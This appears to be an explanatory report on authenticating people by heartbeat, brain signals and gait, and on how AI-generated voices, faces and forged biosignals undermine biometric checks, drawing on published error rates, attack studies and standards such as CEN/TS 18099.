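# Authenticating people by heartbeat, brain activity and gait when AI can synthesize the signals

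## What does it mean to recognise a person by heartbeat, brain activity or walk?

Biometric authentication checks a claimed identity by comparing a bodily or behavioural measurement with one stored earlier. Fingerprints, faces and voices are the familiar examples. For about two decades, researchers have also tried using the electrical activity of the heart and brain, and gait, the way a person walks. Most of these systems have stayed in laboratories. *Biosignal Authentication Considered Harmful Today* (Krish, Paoletti and colleagues, 2024) mentions one exception, the Nymi band, a wristband that recognised its wearer by heartbeat and was in trials with MasterCard in 2017.

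Heartbeats appealed as a way to recognise people in large part because they are hidden. Anyone can photograph a face or record a voice, but detecting the heart's voltage changes requires an electrode. A hidden signal seems more valuable now that software can synthesize convincing faces and voices, although researchers can train the same kinds of software on heartbeats.

### What the sensors measure

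An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Each beat produces a small P wave as the upper chambers activate, then a tall, narrow QRS complex as the lower chambers activate, then a rounded T wave as the lower chambers recover. The heights, widths and spacing of these waves vary with the size of the heart, its tilt in the chest, the paths along which the current spreads and the tissue between heart and skin. *A Key to Your Heart* (2019) shows the beats of eight people side by side, and the differences are easy to see. A hospital ECG has twelve leads, while a smartwatch has one and usually requires the wearer to touch it with the other hand to close the circuit.

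Photoplethysmography (PPG) measures the pulse with light. A small lamp shines into the skin of the finger or wrist, and a detector measures how much light comes back, which changes as the blood volume rises and falls with each beat. The shape of the pulse wave depends on both the heart and the arteries. Remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) needs no contact and estimates the pulse from slight colour changes in the skin of a filmed face. PPG has fewer landmarks than the ECG, mostly just its peaks, so *Heart Signal (ECG) as Vibration Signature for Human Authentication Using TinyML* (2026) rates the ECG as more distinctive.

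An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The skull interferes with the signal, and *A Survey on Deep Learning-based Non-Invasive Brain Signals* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) puts the signal-to-noise ratio at the scalp at only about 5% of that of the original brain signals. Blinks and muscle movements corrupt the recording further. People differ in anatomy, such as the folding of the cortex and the thickness of the skull, and in how strongly and quickly their brains respond to things, so the recording conditions matter. At rest, the person sits with eyes open or closed. In a stimulus test, the person might watch a rapid stream of images for a rare target, which sets off a rise in voltage, the P300, about 300 milliseconds or more after the target appears. In motor imagery, the person imagines moving a hand. Researchers call a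 person's stable EEG pattern a "brainprint". *TopoCryptoEEG* (2026) adds that, unlike a fingerprint, the same recording may also encode a person's health, emotional responses and cognitive ability.

Gait can be recorded by a camera or by the motion sensors in a phone or watch. Software reduces the camera footage to a silhouette or to the changing positions of the joints, while the sensors measure acceleration and rotation many times a second. Limb length, weight, joint mobility, old injuries and habit all affect how a person walks, but so do shoes, a heavy bag and a slippery floor. Heart and brain signals also vary within the same person. A pulse quickens on the stairs, and EEG shifts with fatigue. Recognition therefore depends on finding features that stay stable as these conditions change.

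### From the body to a decision

The international standard for testing biometric systems, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), divides these systems into parts for data capture, signal processing, storage, comparison and decision.

To recognise a person by heartbeat, a system first records a few seconds of voltage through electrodes. It then filters out what did not come from the heart, mainly hum from the power supply and the slow drift of the baseline. Next, it segments the cleaned trace into single beats, usually by finding the R peak, the sharp spike in the middle of each QRS complex. Systems that use EEG segment the recording around each stimulus, or at fixed intervals when the person is at rest, and those that use gait segment it between strides.

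Feature extraction turns each segment into a list of numbers. Older systems mark the onset, peak and end of each wave, then measure the times, heights and angles between the marks, as *Heartbeats in the Wild* (2020) describes for the ECG. Newer systems pass the whole waveform through a neural network trained on many people to produce similar lists for samples from the same person and dissimilar lists for samples from different people. The system can then add a new user by storing one more list, without retraining the network, as *NeuroShield* (Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe, 2026) explains for EEG.

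During enrolment, the system takes one or more samples from the new user and stores a summary of their features, called the template. When somebody later claims to be that user, the system puts a fresh sample through the same steps and compares it with the template to get a similarity score. If the score reaches a preset threshold, the system accepts the claim.

The arithmetic for recognising a person can be quite simple. Tapal and Bagley (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, built an EEG system that measures how strongly the voltages at each pair of 32 electrodes rise and fall together. This gives a symmetric 32 × 32 table, which holds only 32 × 33 / 2 = 528 distinct numbers. The system applies a logarithmic transformation and scales the resulting numbers into a vector of length one. The average of the enrolment vectors, rescaled to length one,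 is the template μ. A new sample with vector q gets the score q · μ, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The system accepts the sample if this score is at least the threshold τ.

That score does not depend on the order of events in time, so a forger would not need to get the order right. More generally, an impostor has to reproduce only the properties of a signal that remain after feature extraction, which is much easier than reproducing a heart or a brain.

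Verification compares a person's signal with the template stored under the name they claim, as a bank login normally does. Identification searches a whole database for the person who fits, with no name given, for example to pick a wanted person out of a crowd by their walk. Some studies of body signals test only closed-set identification, in which the system names the closest match from a fixed group of volunteers, even if the person is a stranger. High accuracy at that task does not show that the system would reject a stranger, which verification and identification both require in practice.

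### Counting the mistakes

A verification system can make two kinds of error. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of genuine attempts that it refuses, and the false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of impostor attempts that it accepts. In the ordinary test, these attempts come from zero-effort impostors, who present their own unaltered signal under another person's name.

Suppose testers collect 1,000 genuine attempts and 1,000 zero-effort impostor attempts and try three thresholds. The figures are invented.

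| Threshold | Genuine attempts refused | FRR | Impostor attempts accepted | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 10 | 1% | 80 | 8% |
| 0.75 | 30 | 3% | 30 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 60 | 6% | 10 | 1% |

A stricter threshold keeps out more impostors and annoys more customers. At 0.75 the two rates coincide, and their common value, here 3%, is the equal error rate (EER). Lower is better. The EER is handy for comparing systems because it does not depend on anyone's choice of threshold, but hardly anyone would run a login there. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the rules of the US standards institute, demand a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better against zero-effort impostors. (The false match rate counts single comparisons. The formal standards define the FAR over whole transactions, which may include several attempts, so two published figures are not always about the same thing.)

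Now suppose an attacker submits 1,000 forged signals at the 0.80 threshold and the system accepts 250. The FAR under attack is 25%. The attacker lift is the FAR under attack minus the zero-effort FAR. Since 1% of impostors would have got in without any forgery, the lift is 24 percentage points. A high FAR under attack does not by itself show that forgery helped. If another system accepts 78% of forgeries but 80% of zero-effort impostors, the lift is minus 2 points, and forging a signal slightly reduces the attacker's chance of getting in. Tapal and Bagley, who report lift alongside the raw rates, found this situation with EEG recorded at rest.

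The zero-effort FAR is the rate at which a system accepts strangers who present their own biometrics, so it doesn't measure how well the system resists deliberate attack. ISO/IEC exclude people who deliberately try to subvert a system from the scope of their testing standard. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, warns in its certification rules, *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), that the FAR provides no information about a dedicated attack. NIST cite the same gap as a reason for allowing biometrics only a limited role. An EER of 1% is therefore not enough for a paper to conclude that its system is hard to fool.

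### Repeated tries

An impostor may try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of getting in at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With a FAR of 1%, the chance that at least one of five tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%. With fifty tries it is 39.5%. NIST allows at most 50 consecutive failures before the system must disable the biometric, or 100 if the system also has a working check for fakes. Whether a given limit is safe depends heavily on the rate per try. Over 100 tries, a rate of one in 10,000 gives a total chance of only about 1%, while a rate of 1% gives 63%. The formula can also convert a success rate over several tries into a rate per try. Krish and colleagues, for example, count an attack as successful if it works within ten tries. A 50% chance of success over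 ten independent tries requires only a 6.7% chance per try.

A verifier that works well at a single login can be useless for searching a crowd, because the chance of a false match grows with the size of the database, just as it grows with the number of tries. Daugman, in *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification*, gives the example of a verifier that wrongly accepts one impostor in 1,000. If it is used to search a database of 200 people, the chance of at least one false match for a person who is not in the database is 18%. With 2,000 people, the chance is 86%.

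Real tries on one target are not independent, however, because the same impostor brings the same heart to the same template each time. If one impostor in a hundred resembles the target closely enough to always get in and the other ninety-nine never do, the success rate is 1% whether each makes one try or five. If instead no impostor succeeds more than once, five tries give a 5% chance of getting in. As long as each try has a 1% chance, the total lies between 1% and 5%, whatever the correlation. ISO/IEC therefore require testers to measure multi-attempt error rates directly instead of calculating them from single comparisons.

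The limits no longer hold when an attacker changes the forgery after each refusal, because each change may raise the chance that the next try succeeds. The overall chance of success can then exceed 5%. An attacker can also gain by choosing whom to impersonate, since false matches may cluster on a few enrolled people whose templates resemble many others, a pattern that can't be seen in an average over all users.

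### Where an attack enters

The whole path can be written on one line: body → sensor → filtering → segmentation → features → score → decision.

In a presentation attack, the attacker offers a fake or copied trait to the sensor, such as a photograph to a camera or an artificial voltage to the electrodes of an ECG reader. An injection attack instead feeds false data into the system behind the sensor, which may never have measured anything. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes injection attacks on remote face checks, in which software replaces the physical camera and delivers a prepared video, or alters real footage before it reaches the matcher.

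Replay refers to the source of the signal, so it can be either kind of attack. An old recording of the target's heartbeat is a presentation attack if the attacker plays it into the electrodes, and an injection attack if the attacker inserts the file at a point after them. Experimenters often give their forgeries to the matching software as files, as Tapal and Bagley did with altered EEG recordings. This tests injection, and the results apply to presentation attacks only if the forgery would pass through a real sensor more or less intact.

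Instead of replaying a recording, an attacker may use a generative model, which is trained on real examples and produces new ones that resemble them. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks: a generator that produces artificial signals and a discriminator that estimates whether a given signal is real or artificial. Training alternates between the two, so that each improves against the other, and afterwards only the generator is used. To build a diffusion model, developers add noise to real examples in small steps and train a network to reverse those steps. The network can then turn pure noise into a new example by removing the noise step by step. Either type of model, trained on many people's heartbeats, will produce a plausible heartbeat that belongs to nobody in particular. To impersonate a specific person, the attacker also needs some information about that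 person to steer the output towards their template.

### Human, live, or the right person?

People discussing synthetic media tend to conflate three questions: whether something is a human, whether the person is live and present, and whether they are who they claim to be.

A bot check tests whether the user is human, and NIST lists it among the hurdles a system may place before a login attempt. Liveness detection tests whether a sample comes from a living person present at the time of capture. Only matching against a template tests whether the sample comes from the right person. An impostor who appears in person is human and live, so matching has to stop them. Liveness detection has to stop a flawless recording of the right person, because the recording will match. The FIDO Alliance therefore tests matching and the detection of presentation attacks separately, with separate pass marks. A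 visible pulse in a video call might be evidence that a living person is there, but it would not rule out a fraudster.

### Why body signals looked promising

Body signals were meant to answer the second and third questions at once. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing*, list the usual advantages: universality, permanence, liveness detection and continuous authentication. Everybody has a heartbeat and a brain, and the personal pattern is supposed to last. A photograph has no ECG, and a sensor worn all day can keep checking identity long after a password would have been entered.

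Proponents also cite secrecy as an advantage. Cameras can capture faces and irises, and people leave fingerprints on things they touch, but brain activity is not on view. For that reason, *An Investigation of Ear-EEG Signals for a Novel Biometric Authentication System* (2025) calls brain activity patterns "non-replicable" and harder to spoof. Zhang and colleagues credit identification by brain signals with "high fake-resistance". Fallahi and colleagues are more cautious, saying they know of no work showing that a person can deliberately imitate someone else's brain activity well enough to gain an advantage, whereas people can copy a gesture they have seen. This seems right for imitation by people, but it leaves open whether a machine could imitate the signals.

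Gait only partly fits the argument, because anyone with a phone can film a person walking. Its supporters rely instead on convenience, since gait can be measured at a distance or by a device in a pocket, and on the idea that whole-body habits are hard to imitate. Continuous checking by gait, heartbeat or brain activity also has a drawback, because a sensor that reads people without their doing anything cannot show that they meant to log in. NIST treats that intent as a separate requirement, which a biometric reading does not always meet.

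Krish and colleagues point out that the secrecy of heart signals rested on a practical assumption, that measuring them normally takes physical contact with the target. Consumer watches that store heart recordings and cameras that estimate a pulse from a face both weaken that assumption. The liveness argument also has a gap. A heart has to be beating to produce an ECG, but the resulting file can still exist later, even after the person has died. Unless the system can verify that a body produced the voltages just now, it has only a series of numbers that a living heart may have produced at some time.

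## How did synthetic media weaken face and voice authentication?

Synthetic signals became a problem for face and voice systems first. These systems still tell people apart very well when nobody is impersonating anyone, but cheap software can now produce speech or video that matches another person's template.

### Cloned voices

Some banks check callers' identities by speaker verification. The software turns a few seconds of speech into a vector and compares it with the customer's template, often using the same cosine score that Tapal and Bagley used for EEG. Developers train it to discard the words and keep what is typical of the speaker, such as the resonances of the throat and mouth. Voice-cloning software uses the same properties to turn a sample of the target's speech into new speech in that voice, either from typed text or by converting what the attacker says. A good clone therefore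 tends to score well even if nobody designed it to fool that particular verifier.

A bank can defend against recordings by asking the caller to repeat a freshly chosen phrase, since the attacker is unlikely to have a recording of the target saying it. This defence fails against voice clones, which, according to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025), can speak entirely new sentences. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) write in *ASVspoof 5* that the newest systems, which have already learned from many other speakers, need only a few seconds of the target's speech.

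In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds Bank account using an AI clone of his voice, made from five minutes of his speech, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. He could see his balance and recent transfers. This showed that the attack was possible, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often it would succeed.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, measured how often cloned speech fools a voice verifier. They trained three open-source cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. The verifier, set for a false acceptance rate of 0.01%, accepted 43.1%, 56.2% and 82.7% of the clones, depending on the cloning system. Cloning accounts for almost all of these acceptances, since the verifier would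 have accepted only about one in 10,000 strangers speaking in their own voices.

Raising the similarity threshold enough to stop most clones from the most successful system would also turn away many real customers. Those clones had an average similarity of 0.679, within the 0.6 to 0.8 range that Hong and colleagues give as usual for genuine recordings of one person.

The paper's abstract mentions commercial verification systems, but the researchers tested a verifier of standard design that they had trained themselves, so the percentages do not describe any particular bank's system. Twenty minutes of speech is also much more than a few seconds. Podcasters and politicians have published that much, but many other people have not.

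A larger test shows the same pattern. ASVspoof is a series of public contests for detecting fake speech, and its organisers run a reference voice verifier to see how dangerous the fakes are. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the latest contest, reported an equal error rate (EER) of about 5% when the impostors were other people, and much higher EERs when they were voice clones.

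### Can software hear the difference?

If the verifier lets clones through, a second program can check whether the speech is synthetic. For this detector, the EER is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fake speech it misses equals the share of real speech it rejects.

ASVspoof 5, a competition to detect fake speech, drew 53 teams. Almost 2,000 speakers recorded themselves on their own microphones in their own rooms. The main test set held 138,688 real and 542,086 fake utterances, and the fakes came from 16 kinds of attack that did not appear in the training data. The best detectors, built on large speech models trained on outside data, reached equal error rates (EERs) of roughly 3% to 4%.

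Wang and colleagues then tested four of the contest's top five detectors on recordings from other collections. All but one of the equal error rates (EERs) rose above 10%, and one reached 26.6%. Most of those collections were older than the contest, so older fakes can also fool detectors. For teams that could train only on the contest's data, the most difficult attack came from an older type of system that joins snippets of recorded speech.

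Hong and colleagues found a similar drop in accuracy. Their best detector had an EER of 0.83% on fakes from the three cloning systems it had trained on, and 24.84% on fakes from eight others. The second test used only 326 recordings, so its EER is uncertain by perhaps six or seven points either way, far less than the 24-point increase. Background noise also raised the EER, to 16.24%, but training on noisy speech brought it down to 2.55%. Developers can prepare for noise more easily than for cloning systems that don't exist yet.

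Later results are consistent with this. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) describes a detector with an EER of 0.16% on the collection it was trained on. When its developers combined it with a verifier, the pair's total penalty for mistakes was 0.04 on that collection and 0.32 and 0.40 on two others. In October, *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reported an overall EER of 3.60% on ASVspoof 5, ranging from 0.48% for the easiest attack to 7.74% for the hardest, a ready-made cloning system that had also given the contest's best-equipped entrants the most trouble.

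The lowest EER so far comes from a vendor. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), published in November, reports 0.14% on the same test set, less than an eighteenth of the best contest result. Detectors can evidently catch up with a known set of attacks, but the attacks in ASVspoof 5 date from 2024 or earlier, and criminals can use newer ones.

An EER also overstates how well a detector would work in practice, because testers set the threshold afterwards using the correct answers, while a bank has to choose its threshold in advance. At the threshold the organisers had fixed beforehand, the top-ranked entry among those allowed outside data gave every recording, real or fake, the same label. A simple rescaling of its scores removed most of the problem.

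Suppose a bank uses Hong and colleagues' detector alongside their verifier, and the two make mistakes independently. If the most successful clones come from software the detector knows, about 0.7% of them (0.827 × 0.0083) get past both. If the detector does as badly as it did on unfamiliar software, about 20.5% (0.827 × 0.248) get past both, and the detector also rejects about a quarter of genuine callers, which is too many for a bank's phone line to be workable.

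### What banks and officials have done

"Your voice is your password" was once a common bank slogan, according to American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*. In July 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprint authentication. He said he was terrified that some financial institutions still accepted it, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says AI Has 'Defeated' Bank Voice ID Protections*. The published tests support the somewhat weaker claim that a voiceprint is no longer safe on its own.

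Banks have responded both by adding to their voice checks and by relying on them less. American Banker found that they were rethinking how far they could trust biometrics in general. In October 2026, Italian banks explained their countermeasures against cloned voices in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Voice cloning e banche*. The FBI added a section on AI fraud to its annual Internet Crime Report in 2026, according to U.S. Bank's *BEC and deepfake fraud*, though such fraud often involves deceiving a person and no voiceprint.

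Amazon set May 20, 2026 as the end of support for Voice ID, its service for recognising callers to call centres, but this is weaker evidence of a retreat from voice authentication than it may appear. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025) quotes a consultant who blames poor investment and lack of expertise at Amazon. Amazon recommended a replacement from Pindrop, another voice-security company, so it was not advising customers to abandon voice authentication.

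### Faces: from the camera to behind it

A printed photograph, a mask or a video on a screen could fool early face checks. Vendors added liveness detection, which looks for signs of paper, screens or masks, or asks the user to blink or turn their head. In Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta, who runs the test laboratory CLR Labs, says the best systems now easily recognise a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera.

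In a remote identity check, such as one for opening a bank account online, people film themselves with their own phone or laptop. An impostor therefore controls the camera and can use software to substitute a fake video for its footage. A liveness check that looks for a screen in front of the lens won't find one, because the fake video is never played on a screen.

Synthetic media also let attackers turn a still photograph into a moving face. *Seeing is Living?* (2022) was an early study of this technique. According to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026), it showed that a face animated from a single photograph could get past representative liveness systems. Current tools can also swap a face during a live call, so when the system asks for a turn of the head, the attacker turns their own and the false face moves with it.

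*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence against such swaps. Six volunteers took part in 108 sessions, 36 as themselves and 72 with another person's face, which the researchers injected through a virtual camera. The system looked for visual flaws while each volunteer held still and then made a random series of movements. It missed two of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and refused four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). With so few sessions and people, the true miss rate could well be several times higher.

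The movements made attacks easier to detect. A randomly chosen attack session looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one 87.8% of the time while people held still and 98.8% of the time while they moved. But covering part of the face with a hand made one of the two face-swapping tools harder to detect than when people held still, perhaps because that tool was set up to cope with objects in front of the face. A challenge that exposed the tools of a few years ago may therefore do little against current ones. Attack sessions also typically took about a second longer to satisfy the system, not counting sessions that timed out, but this delay will probably shrink on faster computers.

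These experiments concern systems that check identity. But in the best-known loss to a face deepfake, the only check was human judgement. An employee transferred 25 million US dollars after a video call with a fake finance chief.

A mask works for one attacker in front of one camera, but someone who has found a way to inject false data into a system can repeat the attack at volume, as experts from the European Association for Biometrics point out in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. The same article cites a forecast of more than 4 billion injection attacks by 2028. The forecast comes from a market report that Biometric Update itself sells with a consultancy, and it is little guide to how many attacks succeed.

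### Why injection needed its own tests

Laboratories had tested liveness detection for years under the ISO/IEC 30107 standards, which cover presentation attacks. Testers hold photographs, screens and masks up to the camera and count how many are accepted. A product can reject all of them and still accept an injected file, because the tests don't cover the data path behind the camera. Firc and colleagues report their error rates in the format of those standards but note that their attacks fall outside the standards' scope.

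In November 2024, the European standards body CEN published CEN/TS 18099, a technical specification for detecting biometric data injection attacks. Security agencies in France, Germany and Spain and the EU's cybersecurity agency had already warned of these attacks, but no national or international standard covered them, according to the specification's introduction in iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*.

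The specification separates the way false data gets in from the data itself, and a defence can work on either. Software might detect a virtual camera, or a protected channel might block anything that didn't come from the real camera. Alternatively, the system might check the data for signs of synthesis, or issue a challenge that a prepared video can't answer. Testers rate each attack by the time, skill, equipment and inside knowledge it takes, and by how hard it is to obtain the target's biometric. A pass therefore means that a product withstood attacks up to a certain level of effort.

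Testing injection attack detection also requires a different way of judging attacks. Andrew Hughes of the face-recognition company FaceTec, who sits on the ISO committee, explains in Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* that biometrics specialists estimate how likely an attack is to work over many trials, while security specialists ask whether the attack succeeded. ISO set up a joint working group of both for the international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, which starts from the European text.

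That version, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, was still a working draft in mid-2026, a stage ISO/IEC had recorded in June 2025. A sponsored article by the test laboratory iBeta, Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), gives 2027 as the planned publication year. That schedule looks tight, since a working draft normally still has to pass committee and public-enquiry stages.

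European trust service providers, the companies that issue legally recognised electronic signatures and similar credentials, have until the end of 2026 to test their biometric checks against both presentation and injection attacks (Singal, 2026, *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*). The US Department of Homeland Security is extending its own tests of remote identity checks to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). Some products already do well, including one from Idemia Public Security that stopped every attack in a laboratory evaluation (Burt, 2026, *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*). That result covers only the attacks the laboratory tried, but it shows that some injection attacks can be stopped.

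Although faces prompted the work, the European specification applies to other biometrics too, so it would also cover injected heartbeats and brain recordings.

### What held up

Face unlock on phones with dedicated depth sensors is much harder to fool with synthetic media, even though it relies on the same faces. Such a phone typically projects a pattern of infrared dots onto the face and measures its shape from how the pattern bends. A deepfake on a screen is flat, so it fails at the sensor. To inject a video instead, an attacker would have to break into the protected connection between the sensor and the matching software, both of which are inside the phone. The phone also limits repeated tries by asking for a passcode after a few failures.

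Most importantly, the attacker needs the phone. Deepfakes made it easy to attack thousands of accounts from one place, but they don't help an attacker get hold of thousands of people's phones.

Depth sensing is only part of this protection, since a carefully made mask or an identical twin also has depth. If a bank's app on the same phone sends an ordinary selfie video to a server, the depth sensor helps little, because the server has to accept a video that may have come from anywhere. Manufacturers could make cameras sign their footage cryptographically, but the European Association for Biometrics' experts do not expect this to become mandatory soon, and many consumer cameras remain unprotected.

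### Four conditions

These cases suggest four conditions under which synthesis weakens a biometric:

1. Attackers can obtain samples of the target's trait.
2. A model can generate that particular person's signal.
3. The forgery has a route into the system.
4. The person cannot replace the trait after a leak.

A forgery requires all of the first three conditions. A voice check over the telephone meets them for anyone whose speech is online, because the bank cannot control what produces the sound at the other end. A remote face check also meets them, unless it can detect the injection or the fake. Face unlock with a depth sensor largely does not meet the third condition, which is enough to protect it even when photographs of the owner are easy to find.

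The first two conditions depend on each other. As cloning models improve, they need less speech, so more people have published enough to be at risk. To meet the second condition, a model's output must match the target's own template, not just sound human.

The third condition usually depends more on the system than on the trait, as the two kinds of face check show. Any claim that a signal is secure or insecure therefore needs to specify who controls the sensor and the path its data takes.

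Either a stolen password or a cloned voice can be enough to let an attacker in, but the clone can stay useful for longer because the owner can change the password. A bank can delete a customer's voice template and make a new one, but if it makes the new template from the same voice in the same way, the old clone will probably match it too.

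## How well do these signals tell people apart when nobody is cheating?

Whether a system accepts a forged heartbeat depends partly on how well the target's own heartbeat matches the stored template. If people's signals drift, the system needs a lower match threshold to keep letting them in, so less accurate forgeries can also pass.

The best ECG and EEG systems have equal error rates (EERs) of about 1% or less when they enrol and test people in a single sitting. When weeks or months pass between enrolment and testing, the EER is usually between 4% and 15%. Researchers score gait recognition by how often the system's first choice is the right person, which is about 80% of the time for the best systems for outdoor cameras.

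### Heartbeats

*A Key to Your Heart* and *Heartbeats in the Wild* followed people over more than one day with consumer-grade sensors. In *Learning Cardiac Features*, Thiebaud, Chauchat and colleagues (2026) used hospital recordings of patients pedalling an exercise bike, and also tried their system on an older public collection of finger recordings.

| Study | People tested | Sensor | Time between sessions | EER, same session | EER, later session |
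|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Key to Your Heart* | 49 | Hand-held monitor, touched with the fingers | 4 months | 2.4–3.2% | 9.7% |
| *Heartbeats in the Wild* | 19 | Chest belt | Days, within one week | – | 16.6–21.9% |
| Thiebaud and colleagues, hospital data | 262 (same session), 64 (later) | Hospital electrodes, eight leads | Median of 346 days | 1.0% | 5.6% |
| Thiebaud and colleagues, finger data | 63 | Finger electrodes | Median of 104 days | – | 3.9% |

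*A Key to Your Heart*, by Nikita Samarin and Donald Sannella, recruited 55 people but had enough data from only 49. In the usual test, each user's classifier learned to tell that user from the other 48, who then played the impostors. A real impostor is unlikely to be in the training data, so Samarin and Sannella repeated the test with the impostor left out of training. They also fixed the threshold in advance. The results were much worse. The average of the two error rates was about 5% within a session and 30% after four months, when guessing would give 50%. Because they made both changes at once, it isn't clear how much each contributed, but a real login system would have to work under both conditions.

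For *Heartbeats in the Wild*, Florian Lehmann and Daniel Buschek had 20 people wear a chest belt during their waking hours for a week, except during intense sport. One person's data was too noisy to use. With one day of enrolment, the EER on later days was 21.9% when the system judged three heartbeats at a time and 16.6% when it judged fifteen. Three days of enrolment lowered the three-heartbeat figure to 19.5%. The EER fell to 9.2% only when the system used fifteen heartbeats and had trained on data from every day, including the test days. Lehmann and Buschek used simple features, the time intervals between the peaks of the QRS complex, so a modern neural network would probably do better. But they had already discarded stretches in which the belt lost the signal, and a person trying to log in during such a stretch would fail.

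Thiebaud and colleagues' results suggest that better methods help. Their network compares two heartbeats and estimates whether they come from the same person, and none of the test patients had been in its training data. But the 5.6% figure depends on eight leads. A smartwatch has only one, and with the best single lead the EER across sessions was 13.5%. The 3.9% on finger recordings shows that one lead can be enough under easier conditions. Those people were at rest, and the system compared templates instead of single beats.

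Hospital archives allow much larger tests. Scagnetto (2026), in *ECG Biometrics with ArcFace-Inception*, trained a network on ECGs from Trieste and tested it there and on two American collections, with more than 200,000 patients in all. At a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 0.1%, the system refused about 3% of genuine matches in Trieste, 18% in the Boston data and 28% in the Atlanta data. Some of that gap may come from data cleaning, because Scagnetto could remove outliers and mixed recording devices only from the Trieste data. Still, a system may do much worse outside the hospital where it was trained.

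### Why published figures flatter

Most published results come from easier tests than these. Thiebaud and colleagues cite a count of 21 ECG studies in which only five of the 32 results came from verifying people across separate sessions.

According to Krish and colleagues, most studies also cut the recordings from a session into segments, shuffle them and divide them at random between training and testing. A heartbeat in the test set may then have been recorded a second after one in the training set, with the same electrode position, posture and background noise, so a system can score well by recognising the recording instead of the person.

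As a baseline for their forged signals, Krish and colleagues rebuilt four published ECG systems and two PPG systems and ran them on four public collections. They trained each system on the earliest part of every recording and measured its EER on the next part. The three ECG systems that use neural networks had EERs of 1% to 17%. The fourth, from *A Key to Your Heart*, had EERs of 29% to 35%, more than ten times the 2.4% in the original paper. The PPG systems had EERs of 1.5% to 15.4% on clinical recordings but 20% to 43% on recordings from wristbands, where the pulse wave has less detail.

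Shuffling does not explain the whole difference, since Krish and colleagues also used each system on data it was not designed for. The tests are still fairly easy because the training and test data come from one sitting. The clinical recordings last eight minutes each and the wearable ones an hour or two, so the results are little evidence of whether the systems would recognise anyone a month later.

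The choice of recordings can matter as much as the method. *From ECG Signals to Representative-Morphology Heatmaps for Biometric Recognition* (2026) reports EERs of 2.43%, 5.79% and 14.92% on three public collections, so the highest error rate is about six times the lowest. The samples being compared did not have to come from separate sessions.

Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe (2025), in *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics*, repeatedly drew groups of 2 to 99 people at random from their EEG data and found that the average EER did not depend on the size of the group, but that results varied much more for small groups. If many teams test small groups and the best results attract the most attention, the published results will make the technology look better than it is. Identification, by contrast, becomes less accurate as the database grows. In Scagnetto's tests, the share of searches that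 put the right patient first fell steadily as the number of patients rose from 500 to 7,000.

### Brain activity

All of these problems affect how to interpret one of the lowest error rates published for brain signals, the 0.14% EER that *BrainNet* (Fallahi, Strufe and Arias-Cabarcos, 2023) reported. It comes from 40 people who played a video game while 32 medical-grade electrodes recorded their P300 responses in a single session. It was the best of three results, and the other two were 1.37% and 2.01%.

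For these figures, the system compared each new sample with all of the user's enrolment samples, kept the best match and applied a threshold tailored to that user. With one enrolment sample and the same threshold for everyone, the EERs were 3.3% to 9.4%. The network had not trained on the people in these tests. When it had, one of the EERs fell from 8.97% to 1.79%, so testing on people from the training data can make a system look much more accurate than it would be for new users. The paper lists the single session, the expensive sensors and the small number of people as limitations.

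*Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics*, by the same three researchers, used a much larger collection, in which 345 people memorised words over 6,007 sessions while wearing one of three medical-grade headsets. The researchers trained a network on 230 of these people and tested it on another 100, enrolling each person from their first session and testing on all the later ones. With one second of signal per attempt, the overall EER was 10.28%. It was 6.7% when sessions were a day apart, 7.2% in the second month and 14.3% after a year. The EERs for the fourth and fifth years were much higher, but they rest on too little data to be reliable.

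Fallahi and colleagues also measured how often the system refused genuine users at the low FARs a bank or a government would need:

| Enrolment and test | Signal per attempt | EER | Users refused at FAR 1% | Users refused at FAR 0.1% | Users refused at FAR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First session, tested on all later ones | 1 second | 10.28% | 43% | 67% | 81% |
| First session, tested on all later ones | 4 seconds | 6.22% | 28% | 50% | 65% |
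| First two sessions, tested on the third | 4 seconds | 1.54% | 12% | 24% | 32% |
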